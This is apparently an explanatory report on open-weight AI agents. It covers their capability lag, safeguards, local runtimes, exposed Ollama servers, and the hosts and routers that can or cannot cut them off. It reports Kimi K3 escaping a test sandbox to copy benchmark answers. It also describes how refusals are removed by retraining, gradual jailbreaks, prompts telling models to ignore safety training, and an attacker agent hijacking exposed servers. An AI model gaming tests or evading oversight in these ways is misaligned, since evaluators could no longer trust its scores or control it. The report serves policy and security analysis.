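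Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmark. Questions from a public benchmark can end up in a model's training data, and developers can train for similar tasks. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on nine public and eight private benchmarks. Open models were roughly four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten on the private ones. The private results are probably the better guide to unfamiliar work, although the two groups also test different skills.

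The lag also varies by subject. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measures it with Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities, on which the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, released in August 2026. An operator choosing a model for hacking would therefore lose more capability by switching from a hosted model to an open-weight one than the general indexes suggest. The Decoder connects Kimi K3's weak cyber results with an accusation by the US science adviser Michael Kratsios that Moonshot trained the model on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. If open models do depend on copying hosted ones, the lag also depends on how well hosting companies prevent copying.

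A single release can close much of the gap, so the measured lag depends on the date. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds a lag of 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4-Pro in 2026. By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek-R1 was only 130 days behind in January 2025, a month after DeepSeek V3. An average over several releases smooths out these jumps, but an operator cannot use it to determine what is available today.

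Models that score similarly on short tasks can differ on longer ones. Moonshot published the following scores alongside Kimi K3. Terminal-Bench 2.1 is an earlier version of the command-line test, and SWE-Marathon tests long software engineering projects.

| Model | Weights public | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-Marathon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Yes | 88.3 | 42.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | Yes | 82.7 | 13.0 |
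| Claude Fable 5 | No | 88.0 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 88.8 | 39.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No | 84.6 | 40.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | No | 83.4 | 14.0 |

GLM-5.2 scores within two points of Claude Opus 4.8 on Terminal-Bench, but Opus 4.8 scores three times as high on SWE-Marathon, which tests longer tasks. Kimi K3 ranks first on SWE-Marathon, but the comparison favors it because Fable 5's safeguards interrupted 35% of the tasks and passed them to a fallback. Moonshot also adapted the test to different graphics processors and took the GLM-5.2 score from Zhipu's announcement. GPT-5.5's low score on SWE-Marathon shows that hosted models can also do much worse on longer tasks.

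Mozilla compared open and closed models using METR's estimates of their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of a skilled person's time, at which it succeeds half the time. Mozilla put open models about 4.4 months behind. The time horizon of closed models was doubling every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag makes theirs about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). Open models would manage tasks of about seven hours when the best closed models managed twelve. Mozilla found that the time horizon of open models was doubling faster, every 3.9 months, so they would catch up if both trends continued.

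All of these estimates compare open models with proprietary models that the public can use. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lag behind the best private models is probably longer than any of these estimates. The programmer can't use private models either, so only the lag behind public ones matters to them. But a government that wants to know how long it has to prepare for an ability before everyone can download it needs to count from when a private model first had that ability.

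### Whether a downloaded model can work for days

An operator can keep an agent running with any open-weight model that does the job reliably, even if better models exist. A programmer, for example, may need one that can read an email, find a fault in a few files and run the tests. New hosted models may tempt her to switch, but her own copy will work as well as before. According to Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, while open models make each task much cheaper once they can do it.

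The lag therefore matters most for agents that compete against opponents. An agent that breaks into networks may face defenders using the newest hosted models, so a six-month-old model could fail against them. The lag matters less for fixing bugs in the programmer's code, because the bugs do not get harder when Anthropic releases a better model.

Moonshot says Kimi K3 can sustain long engineering sessions with little human oversight, a claim Fortune (2026) quoted when the model launched. Benchmark results partly support this claim. Kimi K3 had the best SWE-Marathon score in Moonshot's comparison, but that score was only 42%. It scored 37.8 on Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench, which tests long command-line tasks, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. On Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks, K3 scored 55.95% and K3.1 Pro scored 61.2%.

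Running an agent for longer does not necessarily improve its results. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) ran GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 on thirty machine-learning tasks, using several harnesses. The best result so far improved quickly in the first few hours and then levelled off. If nobody is watching, an agent can keep using electricity or paid inference long after it has stopped making progress.

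Kimi K3 also had trouble finishing a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. In an evaluation reported by Forkast, it reached step 17 on average, while leading American models reached 28.5. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. That success rate might be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly without being noticed, but it would be too low for a business that wanted an agent to manage its accounts.

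Running for days is also different from completing a task that takes days. The programmer's agent works in hourly turns and may need only a few minutes of good judgment at a time, but small errors still add up. If each turn had a 98% chance of going right, independently of the others, the agent would have about a 62% chance of getting through a day without a mistake and about a 3% chance of getting through a week.

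Whether she could leave it alone for that week depends on the consequences of its mistakes. A failed bug fix can wait until she is back, but an agent that destroys its own set-up, as Ash did in the laboratory study, is useless until someone repairs it. The agents in that study also kept asking for instructions. Newer models are better at long tasks, but the benchmarks for those tasks measure how well a model achieves a set goal, not whether an agent given only a general purpose will keep finding useful work for weeks.

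A more capable model can fail in other ways, such as by scoring well through a method its testers did not want. In August 2026, Kimi K3 escaped from a test sandbox and looked up a benchmark's answers online (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). An owner who checks only whether the work gets done could easily miss the same behaviour in an agent at home.

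### Limiting a model before its release

Any limits on an open-weight model have to go into the weights before release. The usual method is to train the model to refuse harmful requests. For Kimi K2, Moonshot started with human-written prompts on subjects such as violence and fraud. One model rewrote them into attacks meant to get around refusals, Kimi K2 answered, and another model judged whether each attack had worked.

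After this training, Kimi K2 passed about 98% of straightforward prompts in the "harmful" category of Moonshot's tests, but only about 65% when the attacker led up to the request gradually over a conversation. According to Forkast, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws.

Refusals are also easy to remove from open weights. They are learned behaviour, and anyone with a copy of the model can change them with further training, which takes far less computing than creating the model did. Refusal training leaves the underlying knowledge in place, so removing the refusals restores access to most of what the developer tried to withhold.

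Developers can instead try to keep a model from learning the dangerous ability, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that the company announced the limits amid growing fears that more autonomous AI would make hacking much worse. According to Constantin, Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training so that the release would not add to what freely available models could do.

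Moonshot compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts, using its own test of exploiting real software flaws. The uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released one 81%, while their predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. The cuts doubled the share of failed tasks, from 9.5% to 19%, which might frustrate an attacker who needed one particular exploit. But the cuts removed only about a sixth of the 57 points that the extra training had added, and the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3.

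The likely reason is that much of hacking is ordinary programming. A model that can find and fix a bug has most of the skills needed to find and exploit one. Moonshot wanted K3.1 Pro to be an excellent coding agent, so it could remove examples of attacks but not the skills behind them. The cuts also probably affected only the new training, because K3.1 Pro started from Kimi K3, whose weights had been public since July.

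Filtering training data may work better when the danger depends on specialised knowledge, such as laboratory methods for growing a virus. A model that has only learned to refuse still contains that knowledge. If the knowledge was filtered out, someone who wanted to restore it would need to find the material, judge its quality and pay for the training. An agent with web access could still look up some of what its model never learned. Filtering also has to happen before or during training, and it risks removing information that legitimate users need.

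Researchers have also tried to make finished weights resist harmful retraining. This is hard because the developer has to choose a defence before release, and anyone with a copy can then try different data and training settings until something works. A method that withstands the attacks its inventors tested may fail against a new one. Even so, a defence that turned an afternoon's work into weeks of expert effort would stop many people who wanted a harmful agent, though not a well-funded organisation.

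One developer's caution has less effect when attackers can download a competitor's model instead. Moonshot reported that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, solved 85.7% of the same hacking tasks.

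## Software that runs models and agents on one's own machines

Running a downloaded model requires an inference runtime, which turns the files into a working endpoint, and a machine with enough memory to hold the weights. An agent that works unattended also needs a harness that starts turns by itself and recovers after a crash. The software is free and easy to install, so which models a person can run depends on their hardware.

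### What an inference runtime does

When a runtime starts, it reads the weight files from disk into memory, where the processor can reach them quickly. When a request arrives, the runtime splits the text into tokens and runs them through the model, which produces a probability for every possible next token. The runtime picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer or tool call is complete.

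For each token, the model also computes intermediate numbers that are used again for every later token. The runtime keeps these in a working memory called the key-value cache to avoid reprocessing the whole conversation for each new token. The cache grows with the conversation and is lost when the machine loses power. An agent can still continue afterward, because the harness keeps its own record of the conversation on disk and can send it to the model again.

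Georgi Gerganov, a Bulgarian programmer, started llama.cpp in 2023 to run Meta's Llama models on a laptop. The software can run a model on an ordinary processor or a graphics card, or split it between the two. Ollama and LM Studio make local models easier to use. Ollama downloads a model with one command and then answers requests in the background, while LM Studio is a desktop application with a chat window. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) points out that Ollama's models are quantized, meaning they store each weight with fewer bits than the originals and lose some quality.

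These programs suit one person at one machine, while vLLM and SGLang are for servers with many simultaneous users. Both process requests in batches, so the graphics card reads the weights once and uses them for dozens of conversations. vLLM also divides the cache into small blocks and allocates them as conversations grow, instead of reserving space for the longest possible one. SGLang can reuse the cache for any opening text that several requests share, which helps with agents because every turn begins with the same instructions.

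Both can spread a model over several graphics cards. *ClawArena* (2026), a benchmark for agents whose information keeps changing, used vLLM to run two open-weight models on four 48-gigabyte cards and allowed conversations of up to 204,800 tokens. Such a server would help a company with fifty agents but would do little for a programmer with one.

### Why one address is enough to change models

Most runtimes accept requests in the format that OpenAI designed for its own hosted models. A request contains the model's name, the messages so far and descriptions of the tools, and the reply contains either text or a tool call in a fixed layout. A harness written for this format can therefore send the same request to a company's servers or to a runtime on the user's own computer. Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw*, a March 2026 guide for people who wanted to move their agents off Claude, describes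 how to connect OpenClaw either to companies that host open models or to llama.cpp running locally.

The switch can cause problems because each family of models marks its tool calls in its own way, and the runtime has to translate them into the shared layout. In vLLM, the operator has to choose the right translator for each model. With the wrong one, a tool call can reach the harness as ordinary text, and the harness then ends the turn as if the work were finished. Hosted models can have similar problems. *ClawArena* ran Claude Haiku 4.5 in Anthropic's own harness because the model did not work with OpenClaw's tools.

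The operator also has to set the longest conversation the runtime will accept. NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* advises at least 32,000 tokens for OpenClaw, and 64,000 or more if the hardware has enough memory. Instructions, tool descriptions and the results of earlier calls use up that limit quickly.

### How much memory a model needs

The space that the weights take up follows from a simple formula:

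bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers have usually published weights at 16 bits each, so a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes. At 4 bits, it takes up 13.5 gigabytes. A quantizing program reduces the weights to 4 bits by dividing them into small blocks, storing a scale for each block and rounding every weight to one of 16 levels on that scale. The rounding makes the model slightly worse at 4 bits and usually much worse at 2.

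Real files are larger than the formula predicts, because the scales take up space and some layers keep more bits. DeepSeek V3.2 has 671 billion parameters and should need about 336 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) ran the model on a Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes of memory and lists its storage as roughly 400 gigabytes, or about 4.8 bits per parameter. That version used Q4_K_M, a format that is very common on home machines.

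The table applies both figures to three model sizes and lists a machine that could hold each one. The prices are what the manufacturers charged at launch, and buyers today may pay much more.

| Parameters | Weights at exactly 4 bits | Weights at 4.8 bits | A machine with enough memory | Launch price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 16 GB | NVIDIA RTX 4090 graphics card, 24 GB | $1,599 in 2022, without the computer around it |
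| 122 billion | 61 GB | 73 GB | NVIDIA DGX Spark, 128 GB | $3,999 in 2025 |
| 744 billion | 372 GB | 446 GB | Apple Mac Studio, 512 GB | $9,499 in 2025 |

The key-value cache needs memory in addition to the weights. Suppose the 27-billion-parameter model has 64 layers, and each layer stores 2,048 numbers per token at two bytes each. Every token then adds about 0.26 megabytes to the cache, and a conversation of 64,000 tokens needs 17 gigabytes, more than the weights. A 24-gigabyte card that already holds 16 gigabytes of weights would run out of memory at about 30,000 tokens. Many newer models store much less per token, and a runtime can quantize the cache too, but the programmer should still leave a good part of her machine's memory free.

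Even when a model fits in memory, the memory's speed limits how quickly it can generate text, because the processor has to read every weight it uses for each new token. According to a guide published by Bitdoze, graphics memory is the fastest, followed by the memory that Apple's processors share with their graphics units, and then ordinary system memory. A model too big for the graphics card's memory spills over into system memory and slows down.

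Mixture-of-experts models run faster than other models of the same size because they use only some of their weights for each token. A small network inside the model selects a few groups of weights, called experts, for each token. The next token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay in memory. Kimi K2 takes up about 520 gigabytes at 4 bits, but the processor reads only about 16 gigabytes of that for each token.

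For graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory or more, NVIDIA suggests Qwen3.6 27B, which uses all its weights for every token. Although the DGX Spark has over five times as much memory as a 24-gigabyte card, NVIDIA suggests a mixture-of-experts model for it with only 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at a time. This is because the DGX Spark's memory is slow, at 273 gigabytes per second. At 4 bits, the 27-billion-parameter model could generate at most about 20 tokens per second on it, while the mixture-of-experts model could in theory reach 180. The higher speed is much more useful for an agent that spends most of its time writing tool calls and reading the results.

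The recommendation for cheaper cards, with 12 to 16 gigabytes of memory, is a model with 9 to 12 billion parameters. Kimi K3's weights alone take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of nearly three of the largest Mac Studios, and conversations would need more. The open-weight models that come closest to the hosted ones are therefore too large for most people to run at home. To run a trillion-parameter model in her office, the programmer would have to spend about as much as a car costs.

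### What keeps an agent running

A runtime only answers requests, so the harness has to start the work. The best-known harness for personal machines is OpenClaw. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, built it for his own work and first called it Clawdbot, a pun on Claude. BitLaunch's *What is OpenClaw/Clawdbot AI?* dates its sudden popularity to January 2026, when he released it as open source. It was briefly called Moltbot before becoming OpenClaw, and a nonprofit foundation now runs the project, according to Amplifying's *OpenClaw Foundation*.

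OpenClaw runs as a daemon, a program that works in the background. The operating system can start it when the machine boots and restart it if it crashes. After a power cut, the programmer's agent would restart without her help, read its instructions, memory and schedule from disk, and continue with its next turn. The conversation in the runtime's cache would be lost, but the harness could rebuild what it needed from its files.

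On each regular turn, the agent goes through a checklist. If nothing needs attention, it sends a standard reply that the harness discards. OpenClaw also has cron jobs, which are tasks scheduled for a particular time, such as a summary of the day's email at seven in the morning. A cron job can run in a separate session and send its result to a chosen channel.

Memory on disk matters most when a conversation gets too long for the model. OpenClaw then prompts the agent to save anything important to its memory files before replacing the older part of the conversation with a summary. An agent on a small local machine reaches this point sooner than one using a large hosted model, so it depends more on the quality of its saved notes.

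*ASTELD* (2026), a paper that proposes a way to classify agents, describes OpenClaw as a personal agent that its owner mostly reaches through messaging apps. The owner can send instructions from a phone while the agent runs on a computer at home.

Software that restarts itself can still fail to do its work. When Shapira and colleagues ran their six agents in February 2026, cron jobs often failed to run until an OpenClaw update on 10 February fixed the problem. Until then, people had to notice the failures and restart the jobs by hand. One agent, told to check its email and respond when appropriate, kept answering the same messages because nobody had specified when it should stop. It took several days to get this instruction right.

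Hermes Agent, which the American company Nous Research released in February 2026, has the same basic parts: a background process, scheduled tasks, memory files and connections to messaging apps. It can also write instructions for itself after finishing a task, so that it doesn't have to work out the procedure again. Both harnesses work with hosted and local models, and the features that keep an agent running are the same with either.

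### How many agents use a local model

There are many figures for OpenClaw's popularity, but they are unreliable. The unsigned *OpenClaw / Claude Subscriber Research Brief*, from April 2026, gives it 3.2 million monthly users, more than 500,000 running instances and 346,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, where a star is only a bookmark. *ASTELD* also cites reports of about 500,000 instances, but describes them as reachable from the internet in late March. If both descriptions were right, nearly every running copy of OpenClaw would have been exposed to strangers. More likely, different sources have described the same number in different ways.

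Tunguz (2026), in *8.9 Million AI Users*, reported that 8.9 million developers used Ollama in July 2026, and named OpenClaw and Hermes among the applications they ran on it. His firm had just led an investment in Ollama, so he had better access to information than an outsider but also an interest in the company's success. The figure doesn't separate people who run models on their own machines from people who use Ollama's cloud. Tunguz himself runs 70 to 80% of his work locally and sends complex tasks to the cloud.

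Users have a financial reason to look beyond the leading hosted models. On 4 April 2026, Anthropic stopped covering outside tools such as OpenClaw under its subscriptions, so people using those tools had to pay for each request. Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead* reports that NVIDIA, which sells the hardware, now designs its agent software on the assumption that agents run locally and use remote models only for selected tasks.

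Many OpenClaw users have moved to open-weight models but run them on other people's machines. OpenRouter takes requests in one format and passes them to many inference hosts. Its *OpenClaw* page lists 504 models that OpenClaw users have reached this way. In the month shown, the ten most popular models handled 8.5 trillion tokens, of which four versions of DeepSeek's Flash models handled about 2.9 trillion. Most of the others in the top ten also came from developers known for open weights. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna was tenth, with 0.125 trillion.

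OpenRouter's figures leave out agents that run entirely on their owners' hardware, because those agents send it no requests. No one seems to have published the share of OpenClaw or Hermes users who run local models. It can't be worked out from download counts, because people never use many of the models they download. Researchers have instead counted the local runtimes that owners have left open to the internet.

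### The SentinelLABS and Censys study

By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, and it requires no password because it is designed for local use. An owner can change one setting to reach the model from another computer, but if no firewall blocks access, anyone on the internet can then use the model too. Following the standard instructions for running Ollama in Docker, a popular system for packaging software, can also expose the model this way without the owner noticing.

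Researchers can find these servers by trying addresses across the internet and recording which ones answer like Ollama. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, did this with Censys, a company that scans the internet. *Silent Brothers* reports that they made 7.23 million observations of 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. The Hacker News puts China's share at a little over 30%.

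Most of the hosts did not stay visible for long. The researchers saw 36% of them exactly once. About 13%, or roughly 23,000, appeared in more than 100 observations each and accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. Of these, 5,000 were capable and reliable, with an average uptime of 87%. Any exposed machines that were supporting agents around the clock were probably among these 5,000.

The models were small, most commonly 8 to 14 billion parameters (26% of hosts), followed closely by two groups of even smaller models. Formats with about 4 bits per weight made up 72% of the formats observed, and Q4_K_M alone appeared on 48% of hosts. The three leading families, Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, all date from 2024 or earlier, before developers began training open-weight models specifically as agents. A typical exposed server could summarise a document or answer a simple question, but it would handle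 the programmer's bug reports poorly.

More than 48% of hosts advertised tool calling. Ollama lists this capability when a model's template has a place for tools, so the label shows only that the model can write a tool call. Carrying out the call requires a harness, which the scan could not detect. Some of these servers surely had one, but the 48% figure doesn't measure how many were running agents. SentinelLABS goes further than this evidence supports. It interprets the figure as nearly half of the hosts being set up to execute code and reach other systems, and considers this the most serious risk in the study.

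SentinelLABS also could not classify every host's network. Depending on the method, 16% or 19% of hosts had no label, and SentinelLABS describes nearly one-fifth of the infrastructure as anonymous. A missing label means that a database did not record what type of network the address belonged to, such as a cloud company's or a home internet provider's. Some company still carries the traffic and could cut it off. A label doesn't identify the owner, but it helps an investigator decide whom to ask.

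At least 201 of the 175,108 hosts, about 0.1%, used standard instructions that told the model to ignore its safety training. But the researchers could see only instructions that the servers exposed, and an owner can also download a model already retrained not to refuse.

The study counts exposed servers, so its results reflect careless setup as much as the use of local AI. It misses owners who keep the default setting or use a firewall or a private network. The programmer's agent and its model could run in her office for years without any scan finding them. The count also includes forgotten experiments and machines that nobody has used for months. The number of self-hosted agents could therefore be far above or far below the number of exposed servers.

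### Later counts

*Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how many servers are open at one time. It reports daily scans, from February 2025 to February 2026, of every address in IPv4, the older and more common of the internet's two addressing systems. The total over the year came close to SentinelLABS's figure, but only about one-tenth as many servers were open on an average day. Half of the open servers' addresses answered on five days or fewer, while 10.3% answered on at least 90.

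One computer can appear several times in a yearly total of addresses, because home internet suppliers often give a customer a new address. This may also explain why the two studies differ on where the servers are. SentinelLABS counted each host once and found 56% of them on the networks of telephone and internet companies. Xu and colleagues gave more weight to addresses that stayed online, and the five networks with the most observations all belonged to cloud or hosting companies. Servers that run day after day are often on hardware rented from a company that can switch it off.

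Some apparent servers are decoys that security researchers set up to attract attackers. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found 21,100 hosts on one day in September 2025, then removed those that seemed to offer more than 45 services at once, which left about half. Censys sent two simple questions to the remaining hosts, and only 1,500 answered at least one. About 87% of the running models took up less than 10 gigabytes, and roughly 1% took up more than 50.

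Other counts rely on different methods. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, in April 2026. It then examined 254 servers in the European Union more closely and found that 8 to 12% had a model loaded in memory at any one time. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) cites a much higher estimate from the security company Cyera. The German-language *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports the latest count, by the security company Rapid7.

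| Source | Date | What it counted | Exposed Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS | 293 days | Every host seen at least once | 175,108 |
| Xu and colleagues | February 2025 to February 2026 | Every address seen at least once | 152,137 |
| Xu and colleagues | 13 February 2026 | Addresses that answered that day | 16,059 |
| Censys | One day in September 2025 | Hosts left after removing likely decoys | About 10,600 |
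| *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* | April 2026 | Entries in Shodan's index | Over 25,000 |
| Cyera, cited by NewMaxx | May 2026 | Estimate | About 300,000 |
| Rapid7, reported by Cornelißen | 10 November 2026 | Open servers found in one scan | 7,675 |

Single-day counts mostly fall between 7,000 and 25,000, so Cyera's estimate looks too high for servers open at once. The methods differ too much for the column to show a trend. Xu and colleagues used one method throughout and found 53% more open servers on the last day than on the first, with a peak and a dip in between. But they scanned only Ollama's usual port, and Censys had found more than a quarter of servers on other ports. None of these figures include servers that run vLLM, which are more likely to hold large models.

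Broader surveys suggest that exposure is still growing. *Companies are building with AI* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Censys found 63% more AI-related infrastructure open to the internet after nine months, though that category includes much more than local models. In September 2026, *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reported that researchers at Mysterium VPN had found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which required a login.

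In Rapid7's scan, 79% of the open Ollama servers listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's cloud. An agent connected to such a server may therefore depend on a provider, so an Ollama server is not a sure sign of local AI. The listing does not prove that the owner ever used the cloud model, though, and most of these servers may have had local models as well.

### Strangers on open servers

An open server also lets other people run a model without an account. Anyone who can reach Ollama's interface can use the models, delete them or install new ones. Rapid7 found signs that strangers had accessed 4,209 of the 7,675 servers (54.8%). Many of these signs were models with names that looked like markers, which someone had probably left to record that the server accepted commands.

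The Hacker News describes a criminal operation that searched for open Ollama and vLLM servers, tested the quality of their answers and sold access to them at a discount. Neither the seller nor the buyers paid for the hardware. In October 2026, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reported that attackers had built an agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency.

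No model provider can cut off an agent like that by closing an account, as long as the models it takes over run locally. The owners of the servers can still lock it out by changing one setting or unplugging a machine, but they first have to notice that something is wrong, and some of the markers that Rapid7 found in November had been there since June. With thousands of open servers to choose from, the agent also might not need any particular one for long.

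## Companies that host open-weight models for others

Dozens of companies run large open-weight models and sell access to them, often for a few dollars up front, so someone who can't afford the hardware can use one without hijacking a stranger's server. Any of these companies can cut off an agent that uses its service. But many of them sell the same models, so the agent's operator can usually switch to another company within minutes.

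### Why people pay someone else to run the model

The largest open-weight models are too big for a personal computer. Kimi K3's weights alone would nearly fill eighteen data-centre graphics cards with 80 gigabytes of memory each. If the programmer bought those cards for an agent that works five minutes in every hour, they would sit idle 92% of the time. A host runs other customers' requests during that time, so each customer pays for only a small part of the hardware.

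Hosts are usually faster too. An agent writing 6,000 tokens in one turn takes five minutes at 20 tokens per second, a realistic speed for a mid-sized model on a desktop machine, and one minute at 100 tokens per second.

Serving a model reliably also takes skilled work. The company Fireworks AI obtains graphics processors, adds capacity when demand rises and moves work away from failed machines, so its customers don't have to build such a system themselves (Bordeaux, *Fireworks AI*, 2026).

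### Where the same model is on sale

Developers often sell access to their own open-weight models. DeepSeek, for example, publishes its weights and also runs its models on its own servers. According to DeepSeek's *Open Platform Terms of Service*, customers use the same account for this service as for its chat website, and the company does not promise to keep the service available in every country. Reuters' *DeepSeek temporarily suspends API service top-ups* (2025) reported that DeepSeek had stopped letting API customers add money to their accounts because it lacked server capacity. DeepSeek's weights were already public, so those customers could buy access to the same models from other companies.

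Independent hosts such as Together AI, Fireworks AI and Groq download the weights and run them without the developer's involvement. Some general cloud companies, including DigitalOcean, do the same. DigitalOcean's *AI Data Privacy* states that the company never passes customers' data to the model's developer. This protects customers' privacy, but it means the developer can't see what an agent is doing with the model.

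Other companies connect customers to hosts. Hugging Face lets people use one account to reach models that run on partner companies' servers. OpenRouter, the best-known router, offered more than 300 models from over 60 providers in 2025.

### How much traffic open-weight models get

OpenRouter's records are the largest public source on how people use hosted open-weight models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed records covering more than 100 trillion tokens. By late 2025, open-weight models handled about a third of the tokens. Over the year to November, Chinese open-weight models averaged 13.0% of weekly traffic and those from other countries 13.7%. The Chinese share rose from a low of 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks.

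DeepSeek's models handled 14.4 trillion tokens over that year, more than the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families combined. But by the end of the year, no single model handled more than a quarter of open-weight traffic. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, went from no use to substantial use within three months. Aubakirova and colleagues take this as a sign that customers can switch easily.

*The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026) found that open-weight models handled 69.1% of the tokens in a weekly snapshot of OpenRouter's rankings, much higher than the 2025 figure. The snapshot covered only the models named in those rankings, so part of the difference may come from the method.

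Neither figure describes the whole market. Aubakirova and colleagues call OpenRouter's traffic representative, but people choose a router to compare and switch models. A company that uses only Claude can buy it directly from Anthropic. Tunguz acknowledges that open models still handle only a fraction of all inference. The data may undercount small models, which many people can run at home. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, questions OpenRouter's finding that models with fewer than 15 billion parameters are losing ground.

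### One request through a router

Suppose the programmer wants her agent to use a DeepSeek model through OpenRouter. Under OpenRouter's *Terms of Service* (2026), she has to be at least 18 and may have to give an email address or other contact details. She buys between $5 and $25,000 of credit at a time, by card or from a cryptocurrency wallet. She then creates an API key and enters it in her harness along with OpenRouter's address.

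The agent's ten o'clock request specifies a model but not a host, so OpenRouter picks one. OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* explains that the company compares the hosts' recent prices, speed, spare capacity and reliability, and checks whether their tool calls come back in the right format. It then picks a host at random, giving better hosts a higher chance. Later requests in the same conversation go to the same host while it still has the earlier text in its cache.

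If that host is overloaded or breaks down, OpenRouter by default sends the request to another host, and the programmer might notice only a short delay. She can also list other models for OpenRouter to try.

An operator can get the same automatic switching without a router company. Nous Research's *Provider Routing* describes Hermes Agent's settings for preferred hosts and fallbacks. LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)* describes software that tries another model or provider after a set number of failed calls. Its developers meant it for outages, but calls also fail when a host closes an account. An operator with accounts at three hosts could lose one account without the agent stopping.

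### What each company can see and block

OpenRouter logs the time of each request, the model and host, the number of tokens and whether the request involved tools. Customers can't delete these logs, but OpenRouter doesn't keep their prompts unless they opt in. It could therefore tell that an account had used tools every hour for a month, but usually not what the agent had been doing.

Hosts have different policies on storing prompts and answers. OpenRouter sorts hosts into those that store nothing after processing a request, those that may keep prompts and answers only to prevent abuse, and those that keep them for longer and may train on them. Customers can restrict their requests to hosts in the first group. By default, Fireworks AI doesn't store prompts or answers for open models, except in a few services that need storage, and logs only metadata such as token counts. Groq said in 2025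 that it discards prompts after answering. Together AI lets customers turn storage off in their settings.

| Company | What it normally keeps | What it can block |
|---|---|---|
| Router | Metadata; prompts if the customer opts in | The customer's access to one model or to all of them |
| Host that stores nothing | Metadata | A request as it arrives, or an account |
| Host that stores data to prevent abuse | Metadata, and possibly prompts and answers | The same, with past requests as evidence |
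| Developer selling its own model | Depends on its policy | Requests and accounts on its own servers |
| Developer whose model another company hosts | Nothing | Nothing on the other company's servers |

A host behind a router may not know who the customer is. If the host notices abuse, it can ask the router to act. OpenRouter's terms allow OpenRouter to suspend a customer at a provider's request. OpenRouter also scans prompts for malware and known images of child sexual abuse.

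A host that stores nothing can check each request as it arrives, but it can't look back for abuse spread over many requests. Anthropic requires 30-day retention for its strongest models so that it can. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) instead previews a system that looks for patterns across related interactions. Axios reported in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) that OpenAI was testing the system with early customers, and that it sends OpenAI only a narrow warning, without the text of the interactions.

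A company that hosts open-weight models could adopt either approach. But a customer who disliked the company's choice could use the same model through a host that stored nothing, whereas Anthropic's customers can't get Fable 5 on other terms elsewhere.

### Rules and identity checks

Among the hosts compared here, Groq has the most explicit rules on hacking. Its *Acceptable Use & Responsible AI Policy* (2025) prohibits offensive cyber operations, automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities, phishing and malware. The company can ask customers what they use the service for and grant exceptions for lawful work. Together AI has no specific rule against attacking other people's systems, but it prohibits material that encourages crime and can suspend a customer to prevent a credible risk of harm to someone else.

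OpenRouter can close an account for any reason and without notice, while Together AI promises to take reasonable steps to warn the customer in writing. OpenRouter also requires written permission before anyone tries to bypass a model's safeguards. Attackers almost certainly wouldn't apply for that permission, though a security researcher might.

Together AI and OpenRouter ask new customers for contact and payment details, but neither company's terms generally require an identity document to open an account. A payment card can identify the customer through their bank, unless the card is stolen, but a cryptocurrency wallet may not identify anyone.

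In 2024 DeepSeek required customers to register under their real names. Its *Terms of Use* allow it to refuse functions to customers whose information it suspects is false, though those customers may object. Customers also can't transfer their accounts.

Groq and OpenRouter prohibit customers from using several accounts to get around limits. To enforce this, they have to recognise when the same person opens another account with a new email address and payment card. It is hard to judge how often they succeed, because hosts of open-weight models rarely publish case reports like those from Anthropic and OpenAI.

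### Why a ban costs so little

If Together AI closed the programmer's account, she could open one at Fireworks AI, enter the new address and key in her harness, and have the agent working again by its next turn. The model might answer slightly differently, because hosts sometimes quantize the same weights to different levels, but its knowledge and abilities would be much the same. By contrast, when Anthropic disabled Fable 5 in June 2026, every customer who depended on it had to use a different model.

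A ban by a router affects a customer more than a ban by a single host, because it ends access to every host available through that router. OpenRouter also keeps the unused credit of customers who break its rules, but a customer who buys the minimum loses no more than $5. A banned customer can still go to the hosts directly or use another router.

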